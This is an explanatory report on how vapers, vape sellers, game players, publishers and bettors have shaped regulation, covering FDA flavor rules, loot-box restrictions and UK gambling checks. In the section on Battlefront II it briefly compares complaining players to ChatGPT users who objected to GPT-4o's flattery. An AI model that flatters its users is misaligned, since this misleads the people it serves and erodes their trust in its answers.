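Vape shops gave vapers places to meet, and some owners used them to encourage customers to vote. KFF Health News' *‘We Vape, We Vote’*, a report from the fall of 2019, counts more than 10 million adult vapers and 20,000 vape shop owners in the United States. Grover Norquist, who runs the conservative group Americans for Tax Reform, called the shops the movement's "megachurches." Mike Moran kept voter registration forms in his two New Jersey stores. Jason Volpe, who owned a shop in Caledonia, Michigan, gave a discount on Election Day to customers wearing an "I voted" sticker.

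Olson's theory fits these shops well. The discount was a selective incentive because only people who voted received it. Customers already came in to buy liquid, so the shops could organize them politically at little extra cost.

Vaping activists often cite the 2016 Senate election in Wisconsin as proof of their power. Senator Ron Johnson, a Republican who had opposed FDA rules on vaping, trailed in the polls that fall. Mark Block, a political operative who owned an online vape store, met at least a hundred shop workers and estimated that their networks reached more than 200,000 voters. Johnson won, and told vapers, "You made tonight possible." The campaign manager for Russ Feingold, Johnson's opponent, said he had seen no money or data to support that claim, and credited voters whom Trump had motivated.

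Johnson's margin of about 99,000 votes supports the campaign manager's view. To account for it, Block's effort would have had to switch about a quarter of the 200,000 voters from Feingold to Johnson, or win Johnson the votes of about half of them who otherwise would not have voted. Political postcards rarely have so large an effect. Block's committee, Vape PAC, raised a little over $3,000 and distributed about 400,000 postcards. That is less than a cent per postcard, so someone else probably paid for most of them.

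But Johnson promised to be on vapers' side, and three years later he publicly urged Trump not to ban flavors. A group can gain an ally if a politician believes it won him an election, even if he is wrong.

"We Vape, We Vote" became the movement's slogan in the fall of 2019. By then, several states had temporarily banned sales of flavored vapes or vaping equipment, and more than a thousand people had fallen ill with lung injuries. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told people to stop vaping until it found the cause. Investigators later linked most of the cases to vitamin E acetate, an additive in illicit cannabis vapes. Vapers therefore had reason to complain when politicians used the outbreak to argue against flavored nicotine.

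Vapers posted the slogan on Twitter, called the White House comment line and gathered at statehouses. A photograph published with WBUR's *Politics, Industry Backlash Stall White House Ban On Flavored Vaping Products* shows people holding signs with the slogan before a Trump rally in Dallas. The Vapor Technology Association, which represents manufacturers and shops, said it hadn't needed to mobilize voters because state and local groups were already doing so. The campaign had real grassroots support, although a trade group has an interest in making a campaign look spontaneous. Many participants believed that vaping had saved them from smoking, even if a shop owner had handed them the registration form.

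### The ban that Trump did not sign

On September 11, 2019, Trump announced that his administration would ban most flavored e-cigarettes, saying, "We can't have our kids be so affected." Two days later he tweeted that he liked vaping as an alternative to cigarettes but wanted it to be safe.

On November 4, the night before a planned news conference, Trump refused to sign the one-page memo that would have put the ban into effect. KFF Health News' *Once Upon A Time Everything Seemed Ready To Go* (2019) summarizes the Washington Post's account, in which an adviser said Trump feared job losses. White House and campaign officials told the Post he also worried that angry shop owners and their customers could hurt his chances of reelection. Lemire and Superville (2019) report in *Trump is backing off banning flavored e-cigarettes* that lobbyists, conservative groups and Republican lawmakers had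 warned him a crackdown could lose him votes. The officials who described his reasons spoke anonymously, but their accounts agree.

To support that warning, the Vapor Technology Association had commissioned a poll of vapers in contested states from John McLaughlin, who also polled for Trump's campaign. Most said the issue could decide their vote. Such a poll probably overstates the effect on votes, because people who are angry about a proposal lose nothing by threatening to vote on it, and a year later many will care more about something else.

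Still, Trump had won Michigan by only about 10,700 votes in 2016. If the country's 10 million vapers were spread evenly, about 300,000 of them lived in Michigan, and 2% of those switching from Trump to his opponent would have been enough to reverse a result that close. Trump could see a risk even if he doubted the poll. He also had little to gain from voters who favored the ban, since few of them were likely to base their vote on it.

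In January 2020 the FDA announced a narrower policy of acting first against cartridge-based vapes in flavors other than tobacco and menthol. Disposable vapes and the bottled liquids that people pour into refillable devices were a lower priority. Vape shops relied heavily on those bottled liquids, so the policy spared much of their business.

The concession that kept shops open for adults also weakened the protection for minors, because it left teenagers an alternative. The FDA later found that its crackdown on sweet-flavored cartridges had led to a substantial rise in young people's use of disposable vapes, such as Elf Bars, in the same flavors. Overall vaping by young people still fell from its 2019 peak.

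### What the FDA asks of a flavored vape

The FDA had another way to restrict flavors. Under the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, a company needs the FDA's permission to sell a new tobacco product, and the FDA must refuse unless the company shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health." The FDA has to consider the whole population, weighing how likely existing tobacco users are to stop against how likely other people are to start.

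The FDA judged flavored vapes by comparing them with tobacco-flavored ones, which few teenagers want. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 smokers who try a tobacco-flavored vape quit cigarettes. If a mango vape also gets 100 to quit, the flavor has no extra benefit to offset its appeal to teenagers, and the FDA would refuse it. If 150 quit with mango, the flavor does have an extra benefit, and the FDA must decide whether 50 more people quitting outweighs the added risk to young people.

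Companies had until September 2020 to apply for FDA approval of products already on sale. In 2021 the FDA denied more than a million applications for flavored products, according to Wiggin's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). By the summer of 2026 the agency had received applications for more than six million vaping products of all kinds and approved 45.

The comparison is sensible, but few companies had the evidence for it. When the FDA rejected NicQuid's liquids in 2024, it noted that the application contained no randomized trial and no study that followed the same smokers over time. NicQuid had submitted surveys, but they did not cover its own products or compare one flavor with another. Even if a customer was quite sure that one of the liquids had helped them quit smoking, their account would count for almost nothing in the application.

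### Two court rulings on the same test

Companies whose applications the FDA denied went to court, often to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Two of them, Triton Distribution and Vapetasia, had applied to sell liquids with names such as "Rainbow Road" and "Crème Brulee." The Fifth Circuit found that the FDA had misled them by telling them how to apply and then judging them by different requirements.

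The Supreme Court rejected most of that reasoning on April 2, 2025, in a unanimous decision recorded in the docket for *No. 23-1038*. Howe explains in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute* that the justices found the FDA's demand for a comparison with tobacco flavors consistent enough with its earlier guidance. But Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the FDA's documents suggested an agency "feeling its way toward a final stance." The justices also sent one point back to the appeals court. The FDA had told companies that their plans for keeping vapes away from minors would be "critical," and then had not considered those plans.

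The Supreme Court explicitly left open whether the FDA should have consulted the public before adopting the comparison. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them, a process called notice-and-comment rulemaking. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit rejected one challenge on this question, which was based on the tobacco law. According to the FDA Law Blog, the court reasoned that the FDA had only interpreted the public-health test more narrowly for flavored vapes.

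On August 19 another panel of the same court accepted a different version, based on the general law governing federal agencies. The Fifth Circuit (2026) held that the comparison had in effect become a rule, because the FDA had applied it to more than a million products and its staff had no real freedom to depart from it. The judges called the result a "de facto ban." They canceled the denials before them and told the FDA to reconsider the rule, adopt it again after public comment, or find another lawful course.

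This victory was procedural and narrow. NicQuid and its co-petitioner had dropped their claims about fruit, candy and dessert flavors after the Supreme Court's ruling, leaving only menthol, tobacco-flavored and nicotine-free products in dispute. The ruling did not authorize any product, and the judges acknowledged that one might agree with the FDA's policy of keeping vapes from young people. Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026) notes that appeals courts now disagree on the question and predicts that the FDA will appeal.

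Companies that made or sold vapes brought the August case. Their customers stood to gain from the ruling but did not join the suit. One of the companies, NicQuid, was based outside the Fifth Circuit's territory but could sue there because it had joined with Wood Creek Vapory, a Texas business.

### The first fruit flavors, May 2026

By then the FDA had approved some fruit flavors. Glas, a small company in Los Angeles, had applied in 2021, and the FDA had at first refused. ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026) reports that the agency's scientists changed their minds in February 2026 and signed off on several flavors, but that a senior official who reported to Commissioner Marty Makary blocked the decision.

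On May 5 the FDA (2026) authorized four Glas pods. Two were menthol, and the other two were mango and blueberry, sold as Gold and Sapphire. The FDA relied on a lock built into the device. Buyers must prove their age with government identification and pair the vape with their phone. The vape stops working when it is away from the phone, and the app periodically checks that the registered owner is using the vape.

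Makary resigned a week later, on May 12. CBS News' *Marty Makary resigns as FDA commissioner after internal tensions* cites a Wall Street Journal report that he had refused to approve the fruit flavors until Trump pressed him to. One source told CBS that he was leaving because of that dispute, but it was probably one cause among several. Anti-abortion groups wanted him gone over his handling of a review of the abortion drug mifepristone, and some FDA officials complained of micromanagement.

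Shortly before he left, the FDA had also posted new guidance that let companies launch certain vapes and nicotine pouches before the agency had fully reviewed them. AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports that some officials responsible for enforcing the rules learned of the change only the night before. Staff then spent hours in meetings trying to work out how to apply it. The FDA had skipped the usual public comment period, and three months later the Fifth Circuit found the same fault in the agency's stricter policy on flavors.

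In June the FDA released a memo explaining the Glas decision. Smokers who tried the company's vapes over three months were much more likely to switch completely from cigarettes. But regulators acknowledged that the mango and blueberry pods had shown no statistically significant advantage over a tobacco-flavored vape. The FDA had based its earlier approvals of menthol vapes from Juul and NJOY on such an advantage. It excused Glas from showing any extra benefit for adults, saying that a locked device would attract few young users.

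That reasoning follows from the test, because if the lock removes nearly all the risk to teenagers, a flavor needs little extra benefit to be justified. The decision depends on how well the lock works outside a study, where an adult can still unlock a vape and hand it to a teenager along with the phone.

The lack of an advantage for flavors over tobacco is also hard to interpret. If 20 of 100 smokers quit with tobacco flavor and 24 of 100 with mango, the difference could easily be chance. With 5,000 people in each group, the same percentages would be strong evidence for mango. The memo does not give the number of smokers Glas studied, so readers can't tell whether the flavors made no difference or the study was too small to detect one. The FDA's memo on Juul's menthol vapes was more than 90 pages long and drew on research with 50,000 people.

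Pediatricians, health groups and parents have also sued the FDA over the new guidance, arguing that it lets companies avoid a review required by law, according to Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*. Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit* reports that the maker of Naked 100, a brand of flavored liquids, has asked to defend the guidance because losing it could push the company's products off shelves.

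### Whose influence was it?

Users probably mattered more than sellers in 2019. Trump's advisers described a fear of losing votes, and 10 million vapers had far more votes than 20,000 shop owners. But the shops organized many of the voters, a trade group paid for the poll, and lobbyists carried the warning to the White House. The fear of job losses also concerned sellers and their employees. Customers' anger strengthened the lobbyists' threat, but Trump might not have known how angry they were without the sellers.

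By 2026 the sellers were more prominent. AP links the new guidance to months of complaints about Makary from industry lobbyists close to the White House. In September, Altria (2026), the parent company of the vape maker NJOY, supported its subsidiaries' suit against the FDA over a backlog of millions of applications. Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule* reports that another tobacco company's vaping business sought to join. Later that month the FDA said it was reconsidering how it reviews nicotine products. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favors flavored vapes, quotes a trade group that called this "an encouraging and long-overdue course correction."

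A subsidiary of Reynolds American, which owns the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, also donated around $10 million to the main political committee supporting Trump during the 2024 campaign. That September, after meeting the head of the Vapor Technology Association, Trump promised to "save Vaping again." A donation that large can get a politician's attention, but it doesn't establish why Trump later pressed Makary. He may have remembered 2019 and still regarded vapers as his voters. If so, Truman's argument about politicians who anticipate a group's anger would apply, as would Olson's objection that the argument is hard to test.

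Sellers had conflicting interests. Altria and R.J. Reynolds complained that illegal Chinese vapes were flooding the market while their own products waited for approval. Strict enforcement against unauthorized vapes would therefore help both companies but hurt shops that sold those vapes.

The sellers' gains also did not always match what users had asked for. Volpe wanted to keep the blueberry maple syrup liquid he used in a refillable device. The May authorization covered a blueberry pod that works only near a registered phone.

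### California's voters

In August 2020, California's legislature banned shops from selling most flavored tobacco products, including vapes and menthol cigarettes, starting in January 2021. Tobacco companies, led by R.J. Reynolds and Philip Morris USA, paid for a petition drive that forced a statewide vote and suspended the law until then. In November 2022, about 63% of voters chose to keep the ban by approving Proposition 31, and it took effect that December.

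A referendum reduces the advantage that small groups have in Olson's theory. Parents who mildly favored a ban would be unlikely to travel to the state capitol to say so, but voting for it took almost no effort once they were filling in a ballot. Vapers made up about 4% of adults nationally, so even if every vaper in California had voted against the ban, they would have needed many allies who didn't vape to defeat it.

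Money also helped the ban's supporters, who outspent the tobacco companies. Their largest donor was Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. One very rich person who cares about a cause can fund a campaign that millions of people who care only a little would struggle to organize. It is unclear from the vote whether the ban would have survived without him, and California's voters may also be more willing than most Americans to restrict tobacco.

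The companies lost the vote but gained almost two years of sales, because the petition alone was enough to suspend the law. Paying for signatures could therefore make sense even if they expected to lose.

### Do flavor bans send people back to cigarettes?

The users' best argument is that a ban on flavored vapes will lead some people to smoke. Global Action (2024) made this argument in a brief to the Supreme Court, saying that flavors make vapes more useful for reducing harm. There is good evidence that vapes help people quit smoking. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical research, estimated in 2024 that 8 to 10 of every 100 people who try to quit smoking with nicotine vapes succeed, compared with 6 of 100 who use products such as patches and gum.

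There is less evidence that flavors in particular help smokers quit. In 2020 Abigail Friedman and SiQing Xu found that adult smokers who took up vapes in other flavors had more than twice the odds of quitting as those who took up tobacco-flavored ones. The estimate was imprecise, with a plausible range from almost no difference to five times the odds. The smokers also chose their own flavors, and those who avoided tobacco flavor may already have been keener to get away from the taste.

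Friedman, Michael Pesko and Travis Whitacre used surveys of about 242,000 people aged 18 to 29 to compare states that restricted flavored vapes with states that did not. They reported in JAMA Health Forum in 2024 that the restrictions reduced daily vaping by 3.6 percentage points and increased daily smoking by 2.2 points, relative to the other states. That is about three more daily smokers for every five fewer daily vapers.

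Those figures allow a rough test of whether a ban reduces total harm. A ban that leads to 3.6 fewer daily vapers and 2.2 more daily smokers does so only if vaping is more than 2.2/3.6, or about 61%, as harmful as smoking. Most health researchers put the harm of vaping well below that. The calculation leaves out people who vape or smoke only occasionally, and teenagers who would never have started on nicotine without sweet flavors. Those teenagers are the FDA's main reason for restricting flavors.

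Sales data also suggest that flavor restrictions led some vapers to smoke instead. Friedman, Pesko and two other researchers estimated that shops sold about 12 more cigarettes for every small vape pod that the restrictions kept them from selling. Juul marketed a pod of that size as roughly equal to a pack of 20 cigarettes, so smoking would have replaced more than half of the lost vaping. But retail scanner data miss many sales in vape shops and online, where people might go to find a banned flavor.

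In a 2024 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research on bans in seven states, Henry Saffer and colleagues also found that young adults vaped less and smoked more, but they found no effect on vaping or smoking among people aged 25 and over. That weakens the claim that bans drive long-term adult vapers back to cigarettes, though it also suggests that many of them kept vaping, perhaps with flavors from another state.

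In an early study of teenagers, published in 2021, Friedman reported that high school students' odds of smoking doubled in San Francisco, relative to other school districts, after the city banned flavored tobacco. Critics pointed out that the city's students had answered the survey in late 2018, before officials began enforcing the ban, so the study may have measured the wrong period. National figures are somewhat reassuring, since the share of high school students who vaped fell from 27.5% in 2019 to 7.8% in 2024, and smoking fell too. However, many things changed in those years, and flavored disposables remained easy to find.

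Massachusetts provides the strongest evidence against the users' argument. In June 2020 it stopped sales of menthol cigarettes as well as flavored vapes. Samuel Asare and colleagues reported in JAMA Internal Medicine that sales of other cigarettes then rose, but by much less than menthol sales fell, so total cigarette sales declined compared with other states. Some smokers undoubtedly bought menthols in New Hampshire instead, which would make the true decline smaller.

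Massachusetts may have had different results because it banned menthol cigarettes as well as flavored vapes. In a state that bans only flavored vapes, someone who can no longer buy mango vapes can switch to menthol cigarettes, but in Massachusetts the remaining substitutes are less appealing. The ban that Trump abandoned in 2019 would have left menthol cigarettes on sale everywhere, so the vapers who warned that it would increase smoking had a reasonable case, at least for young adults.

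## Did players defend loot boxes?

Players mostly did not defend loot boxes. In the best-known campaign, in November 2017, players pressed Electronic Arts (EA) to change the loot boxes in *Star Wars Battlefront II*, and EA suspended purchases. When governments later tried to restrict loot boxes, most of the resistance came from publishers, trade bodies and investors. Some players complained or found ways around the rules, but there is little evidence that they organized to keep loot boxes on sale.

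### The revolt over Battlefront II

Loot boxes in *Battlefront II* contained random "Star Cards," some of which made a character stronger in online battles. Players could earn the boxes or pay for them, so someone who had bought the game for $60 could lose to an opponent who had spent more. Famous characters were also slow to unlock. Darth Vader required 60,000 credits, which players earned in battle, and one player on Reddit estimated that earning that many would take 40 hours.

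EA answered on Reddit that it wanted to give players "a sense of pride and accomplishment." Readers gave the comment more than 600,000 downvotes, the most in the site's history. EA cut the credits needed to unlock Darth Vader by 75%, but players stayed angry. On November 16, hours before the game's full release, EA switched off all in-game purchases. It brought them back in the spring of 2018 for cosmetic items only. Like the ChatGPT users who complained about GPT-4o's flattery, these players wanted to keep the product but remove one part of it.

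The players had influence partly because many potential customers had not yet bought the game. Disney, which owns Star Wars, may also have helped them, since the Wall Street Journal reported that it had complained to EA about the outcry. But the players' victory covered only one game. EA kept selling random packs of footballers in its *FIFA* series, and the mode that used them brought in about $1.6 billion in the year to March 2021.

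The protest also drew officials' attention. Belgium's Gaming Commission, which regulates gambling, announced that month that it was examining *Battlefront II* and another game, *Overwatch*. In Hawaii, the state legislator Chris Lee called *Battlefront II* "a Star Wars-themed online casino."

Players seem to have objected more to paid advantages than to chance. The loot boxes in *Overwatch* held only cosmetic items and provoked much less anger. When its developer, Blizzard, replaced them with a shop in 2022, some players missed them because they had been able to earn the boxes without paying. This may be the closest players have come to defending loot boxes. Blizzard brought them back in February 2025 but did not sell them directly.

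### What Belgian players lost, and how they got around it

In April 2018 the Gaming Commission concluded that the paid loot boxes in *FIFA 18*, *Overwatch* and *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* were illegal gambling. The ruling did not cover *Battlefront II* because EA had already suspended purchases. Belgium passed no new law. Leon Xiao, who researches loot box law at Queen Mary University of London, explains in *Breaking Ban* that the commission relied on existing gambling law and threatened to have companies prosecuted. In theory a company could sell loot boxes with a license, but the university's *Study claims country-wide loot box ban isn’t “practically achievable”* quotes him as saying that no company can get one. Belgian adults therefore could not legally buy loot boxes, although they could bet in a casino.

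According to MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study*, Nintendo, EA, Valve and Psyonix complied with the ban and stopped selling loot boxes in Belgium. To comply, Nintendo withdrew two mobile games altogether, so people who had never paid for a loot box lost the games too.

In 2018, 2K, the publisher of the *NBA 2K* basketball games, told Belgian players that it considered its games legal and suggested that those who agreed contact their government representatives. Belgium didn't change its position, and there is no sign that many players wrote. American vape shops had more success with a similar request, but they saw their customers in person and could hand them a voter registration form.

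Belgian players had a reasonable complaint about their country's restrictions on loot boxes. *What did players think about Belgium's 'ban' on loot boxes?* (Xiao and Denoo, 2023) points out that restricting spending can make competition less fair where loot boxes give an advantage. A Belgian who can't buy packs may still face a French opponent who can. Xiao and Denoo's early reading of App Store reviews suggested that the rule had stopped some players from buying loot boxes and affected their play. Konami, the publisher of *eFootball*, apologized to Belgian players for selling them loot boxes by mistake, and the main Reddit thread about it began "I'm furious."

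But these complaints did not amount to a campaign. Xiao and Denoo collected every Belgian App Store review posted since April 2018 for two games that blocked purchases. They found only about 100 reviews, on any subject, in more than four years. The two games were not among the most famous, so the number is weak evidence about Belgian players in general.

Players who could easily evade the rule and still buy loot boxes had little reason to write to a politician. The two games blocked purchases by checking the player's internet address, but Xiao found that a player could get past the check with a VPN, a service that makes a device appear to be in another country. In a separate 2023 paper, Denoo and four colleagues studied how Belgian teenagers got around the restriction.

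Xiao (2023), in *The Belgian 'ban' on loot boxes did NOT work*, reports that players in Belgium could still buy loot boxes with real money in 82 of the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in mid-2022, four years after the commission's decision. In a similar survey of the British App Store in 2021, when Britain had no such ban, Xiao and two colleagues had found loot boxes in 77 of the top 100. Belgium's justice minister accepted the Belgian result and blamed a lack of funding and the difficulty of monitoring more than a million games on Apple's store alone.

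The 82% figure is a reliable count. Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”* confirms that reviewers approved Xiao's plan before the data existed, so Xiao could not have adjusted the method to suit the result. But the figure doesn't measure how many companies obeyed the ban. If ten games left Belgium and ten others with loot boxes replaced them in the top 100, the share would stay the same.

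The lack of enforcement also makes it hard to know what Belgian players thought of the ban. They may have stayed quiet because they agreed with it, or because they could still buy loot boxes in most of the games they played. Belgium is therefore a poor test of how players would react to a restriction that worked.

At least one Belgian case, by contrast, challenged loot boxes. *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media* reports that in 2025 a Belgian court asked the EU's highest court for guidance in a claim against Apple. The parties settled before the EU court could rule.

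### Publishers, trade bodies and investors

Sellers had more to lose than any player. The Next Web's *Europe is coming for loot boxes, and the games industry is bracing* cites an S&P estimate that chance-based purchases earned game companies about $23 billion worldwide in a year. A company earning even a small part of that can easily justify paying lawyers.

The Dutch gambling authority found that the packs in EA's *FIFA* games were unlicensed gambling and imposed penalties of up to €10 million. A lower court agreed in 2020, but EA appealed, and in March 2022 the country's highest administrative court canceled the penalties. It held that the packs were not a separate game of chance, because most players obtained and used them as part of a football game that depended on skill. Players' habits therefore served as evidence for EA, but there is no sign that a campaign by players affected the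 judges.

In Britain, a parliamentary committee recommended in 2019 that the government ban sales of loot boxes to children. The government asked for evidence the next year and received more than 30,000 responses to its survey of players. In July 2022 it decided not to change gambling law and asked the industry to protect players instead. It argued that a ban for children might lead more of them to use adult accounts, which have fewer protections. A year later Ukie, the industry's trade body, published 11 principles, including disclosing the odds and keeping under-18s from buying loot boxes without a parent's consent.

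The large response shows that many British players cared about loot boxes. It doesn't show that they wanted self-regulation, since the survey was about their experiences and open to anyone. The government was mainly concerned about the side effects of legislation, not the loss to adults who enjoyed loot boxes. The industry got the outcome it preferred, but Xiao and Denoo write that companies have generally complied poorly with loot box rules, including those the industry sets for itself.

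China's regulator met resistance within hours of publishing draft rules for online games on December 22, 2023. The rules would have required spending limits, banned rewards for logging in every day or topping up an account repeatedly, and stopped games from offering random draws to minors. Shares in Tencent, the country's largest games company, closed about 12% lower that day, and those of its rival NetEase fell by about a quarter. Chinese games companies lost roughly $80 billion in market value. The regulator promised to study the concerns, and in January 2024, a day after the public comment period ended, the draft disappeared from its website.

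Shares fell when players had hardly begun to comment, so investors are the more likely cause of the government's retreat. The government was also trying to revive a weak economy and had reason to avoid frightening investors. But investors sold because they expected players to spend less under the new rules, so players' spending affected the outcome even if few of them objected to the draft.

### Why the biggest spenders did not organize

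Olson's theory seems to predict a different result. People who spend heavily on loot boxes are a small group with a large stake, so they should have been easier to organize than the millions of ordinary players who resented loot boxes. In a 2021 report for the charity GambleAware, James Close and Joanne Lloyd found that about 5% of loot box buyers accounted for around half of all spending. If so, the average buyer in that 5% spent about 19 times as much as the average buyer in the rest.

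Part of the explanation may be that many heavy spenders are not satisfied customers. Close and colleagues combined data on more than 7,000 buyers and found that companies profited disproportionately from people at risk of gambling problems, not from people with high incomes. The data came from surveys at one point in time, so they can't show whether loot boxes caused the gambling problems.

These studies did not ask heavy spenders why they had not campaigned, so the rest is interpretation. Some probably regret the money they spent and would be relieved if the offer disappeared. Others may enjoy their purchases but expect hostility if they say so on a forum, because fellow players believe they bought their victories. A vaper could tell a legislator that flavors had helped them quit smoking, and many of GPT-4o's defenders could say it had comforted them in a hard time. A player who asked to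 keep paying for better footballers in a game would be much less likely to win sympathy.

Heavy spenders could also leave it to the publishers to oppose restrictions, since publishers had the same interest and far more money. Most restrictions also stop only future purchases, so players keep the cards they already own, whereas a user who loses a companion chatbot loses something they have spent months building. These explanations would be fairly easy to test by asking heavy spenders whether they would support a monthly limit on their own purchases.

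### New limits in Brazil and the European Union

Brazil has gone further than most countries by banning loot boxes in games aimed at minors or likely to be accessible to them. The ban is part of a law on protecting children online that took effect in March 2026, according to PC Gamer's *Brazil's president has signed a ban on selling loot boxes to minors*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that a later decree requires companies either to verify players' ages or to offer minors a version without loot boxes.

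Public pressure helped pass the law. According to Carvalho (2025), the bill had stalled until a video by the influencer Felca stirred public support. The video was mainly about adults exploiting children online, so people were supporting child protection in general more than a loot box ban.

Because of the law, some teenagers have already lost access to whole games, not just to loot boxes. Riot Games, which makes *League of Legends*, blocked Brazilians under 18 from all its games that would carry an adult rating. Riot called this "a temporary approach" while it worked to restore the original ratings in early 2027, according to Esports Radar. One professional player who was a month short of 18 could practice only on special accounts that Riot owned. Blocking a whole game gives every young player a reason to object, including those who never bought a loot box.

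Other companies had not introduced age checks by October. Correio Braziliense's *Governo quer aperto na fiscalização sobre jogos com loot boxes* (2026) reports that the justice ministry found no such checks in six of the 15 most popular games with loot boxes, including *Call of Duty* and *Genshin Impact*. The ministry called its survey preliminary and did not accuse the companies of breaking the law, but it asked the data protection agency to monitor them.

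On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act. The act would ban paid loot boxes for under-18s, require games to disclose the odds, and let every player switch loot boxes off (The Next Web, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text.

The industry objected to the law at once. Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026) quotes two trade bodies that said it would leave "millions of European players with fewer games and less choice." CADE's *EU weighs stricter rules for addictive gaming features* reports that consumer groups, which also claim to represent players, had asked for an outright ban on paid loot boxes, for adults as well as children.

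The draft law's effect depends largely on which games it would treat as aimed at minors. Petrov (2026) notes in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* that since June, PEGI, the European age-rating system, has rated games with paid random items at least 16. The rating of *EA Sports FC*, the football game that succeeded *FIFA*, rose from 3 to 16. The trade bodies believe that the draft would treat any game rated below 18 as directed at children. If they are right, a publisher that wanted to keep selling paid random items would need an adult rating, and teenagers could lose access to *EA Sports FC*.

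European players have organized around this law to stop publishers from shutting down games that people have already bought, not to defend loot boxes. When the Commission consulted the public in 2025, it received about 3,000 responses in the first two weeks, mostly from gamers, and many asked for this protection. The Commission rejected a binding rule in June 2026, and Petrov reports that the campaign, Stop Killing Games, now plans to ask members of the European Parliament to add one. Its supporters resemble GPT-4o's defenders more than loot box buyers do, because they are trying to keep something they already use.

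## Have gamblers stopped checks on what they can afford to lose?

British gamblers have not stopped the checks, but with the racing industry's help they have probably delayed and softened them. The government proposed financial risk assessments in April 2023. Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission, decided in July 2026 to introduce them in stages, but by the start of December 2026 it had not announced when the first stage would begin.

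### What a check involves

A financial risk assessment looks for signs that a high-spending online gambler is in financial trouble. It leaves out people who bet at a racecourse or in a betting shop.

Under the final rules, customers aged 25 or over will need a check if their net deposits (the money paid into an account minus the money withdrawn) exceed £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days. Suppose a man pays in £800 one morning, withdraws £500 after a winning bet, and pays in another £600 that evening. His net deposit is £900, so he doesn't need a check. If he leaves the £500 in his account and pays in the £600 anyway, his net deposit is £1,400 and he needs a check, even if his bets have made money that day.

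The bookmaker then sends the customer's details to a credit reference agency, which keeps records of how people repay their debts. Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments update*, explains that the agency returns an overall rating and four pieces of information: whether the customer has defaulted on a debt, and whether they have multiple arrears, significant arrears, or a debt management plan. A missed phone bill counts for much less than a year of missed mortgage payments, and the check doesn't affect the customer's credit score.

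The check also doesn't cover income, which is why the Commission objects when people call it an affordability check. Someone who earns £20,000 a year and loses half of it could pass, as long as they had kept up with their bills. Customers who reach the threshold can keep gambling. If the check finds a problem, the bookmaker decides how to respond, for example by sending fewer promotions or helping the customer set a deposit limit.

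Bettors objected to the loss of privacy and asked why nobody checked their finances when they bought a car. They also feared demands for bank statements and warned that people would move to unlicensed sites to avoid them. People who didn't oppose the checks worried about privacy too. Most gamblers interviewed for the Gambling Commission's *Exploring gambler attitudes towards Financial Vulnerability and Financial Risk Check proposals* were uncomfortable with gambling companies seeing their credit data, because they didn't trust the companies. The Commission says its rules will forbid bookmakers from using the data commercially.

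### The checks bookmakers already made

Much of the anger came from checks that bookmakers were already making. These often required customers to send in financial documents, and many customers never learned why. The Commission had set no thresholds for such checks, but it expected bookmakers to spot customers at risk of harm and fined some that failed, which gave bookmakers good reason to ask for documents. They also asked for them to guard against money laundering or for commercial reasons.

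In the Commission's survey of 1,000 gamblers, 14% said a gambling company had required details of their finances in the past year. Among daily gamblers, 32% said so, though the survey included only 97 of them. Some of the gamblers interviewed suspected that companies asked for financial information to avoid paying out large winnings.

The government presented its proposal as a remedy for the requests bettors hated. Credit agencies would supply the information directly, so most customers would no longer have to send anything. Opposing the new checks was still reasonable for bettors who doubted that bookmakers would stop asking. Nevin Truesdale, chief executive of the Jockey Club, which owns racecourses including Cheltenham and Aintree, did not distinguish the new checks from the existing ones. In Racing TV's *Racing industry comes together with petition against affordability checks*, he called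 "the proposed and ongoing affordability checks" an infringement of personal freedom.

Vixio's *UK Financial Risk Checks Findings "Very Favourable" But Consumers Confused About Affordability* reports that in 2025 bookmakers were still telling many customers that certain thresholds triggered affordability checks, although no such rule existed.

### The petition and the debate

The Commission had already asked for opinions before the government set out its plans in the 2023 white paper. A call for evidence that closed in February 2021 mentioned a loss of £100 a month as the lowest likely trigger for a check, according to the Racing Post's *Gambling Commission slammed for 'unacceptable' decision*. GGB News' *U.K. Public Opposes Gambling Affordability Checks, says Survey* reports that 42% of the 12,000 people who responded would refuse requests for additional information.

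After the white paper, the Commission proposed two kinds of check. The lighter one, a financial vulnerability check, would use public records such as bankruptcies and court judgments. A net loss of £125 in a month or £500 in a year would trigger it. The other, a financial risk assessment, would follow a net loss of £1,000 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days.

The Racing Post, the sport's daily newspaper, attacked the plans so often that the Commission wrote an open letter to its readers. The Institute of Licensing's *Financial risk check proposals* (2023) reports that the Commission complained of months of "imbalanced stories." That November, Truesdale started a petition on Parliament's website, *Stop the implementation of betting affordability/financial risk checks*, warning that bettors might have to prove they could afford their hobby after losing as little as £1.37 a day.

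That figure is £500 a year divided by 365, and it was misleading because at that level the proposal required only a search of public records. The customer would not have had to prove anything. The figure is more useful for showing how many people the plans would reach. The Commission expected about 20% of accounts to qualify for the lighter check, compared with about 3% for the full assessment. Of 12 bettors the Racing Post consulted, 11 expected to reach the threshold for the lighter check, but only one expected to reach the higher threshold.

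The petition passed the 10,000 signatures needed for a government reply within hours. It had more than 75,000 after about a week, when the Horseracing Bettors Forum, which represents people who bet on racing, urged others to treat it as a vote on the checks. It needed help from the trainer Nicky Henderson to reach 100,000, the level at which Parliament considers a debate. Racing and Sports reports that his open letter went to customers of the channel Racing TV. The petition closed with 103,537 signatures. Signatures seem to have almost stopped once it reached 100,000, which makes sense because more would not have entitled it to anything further.

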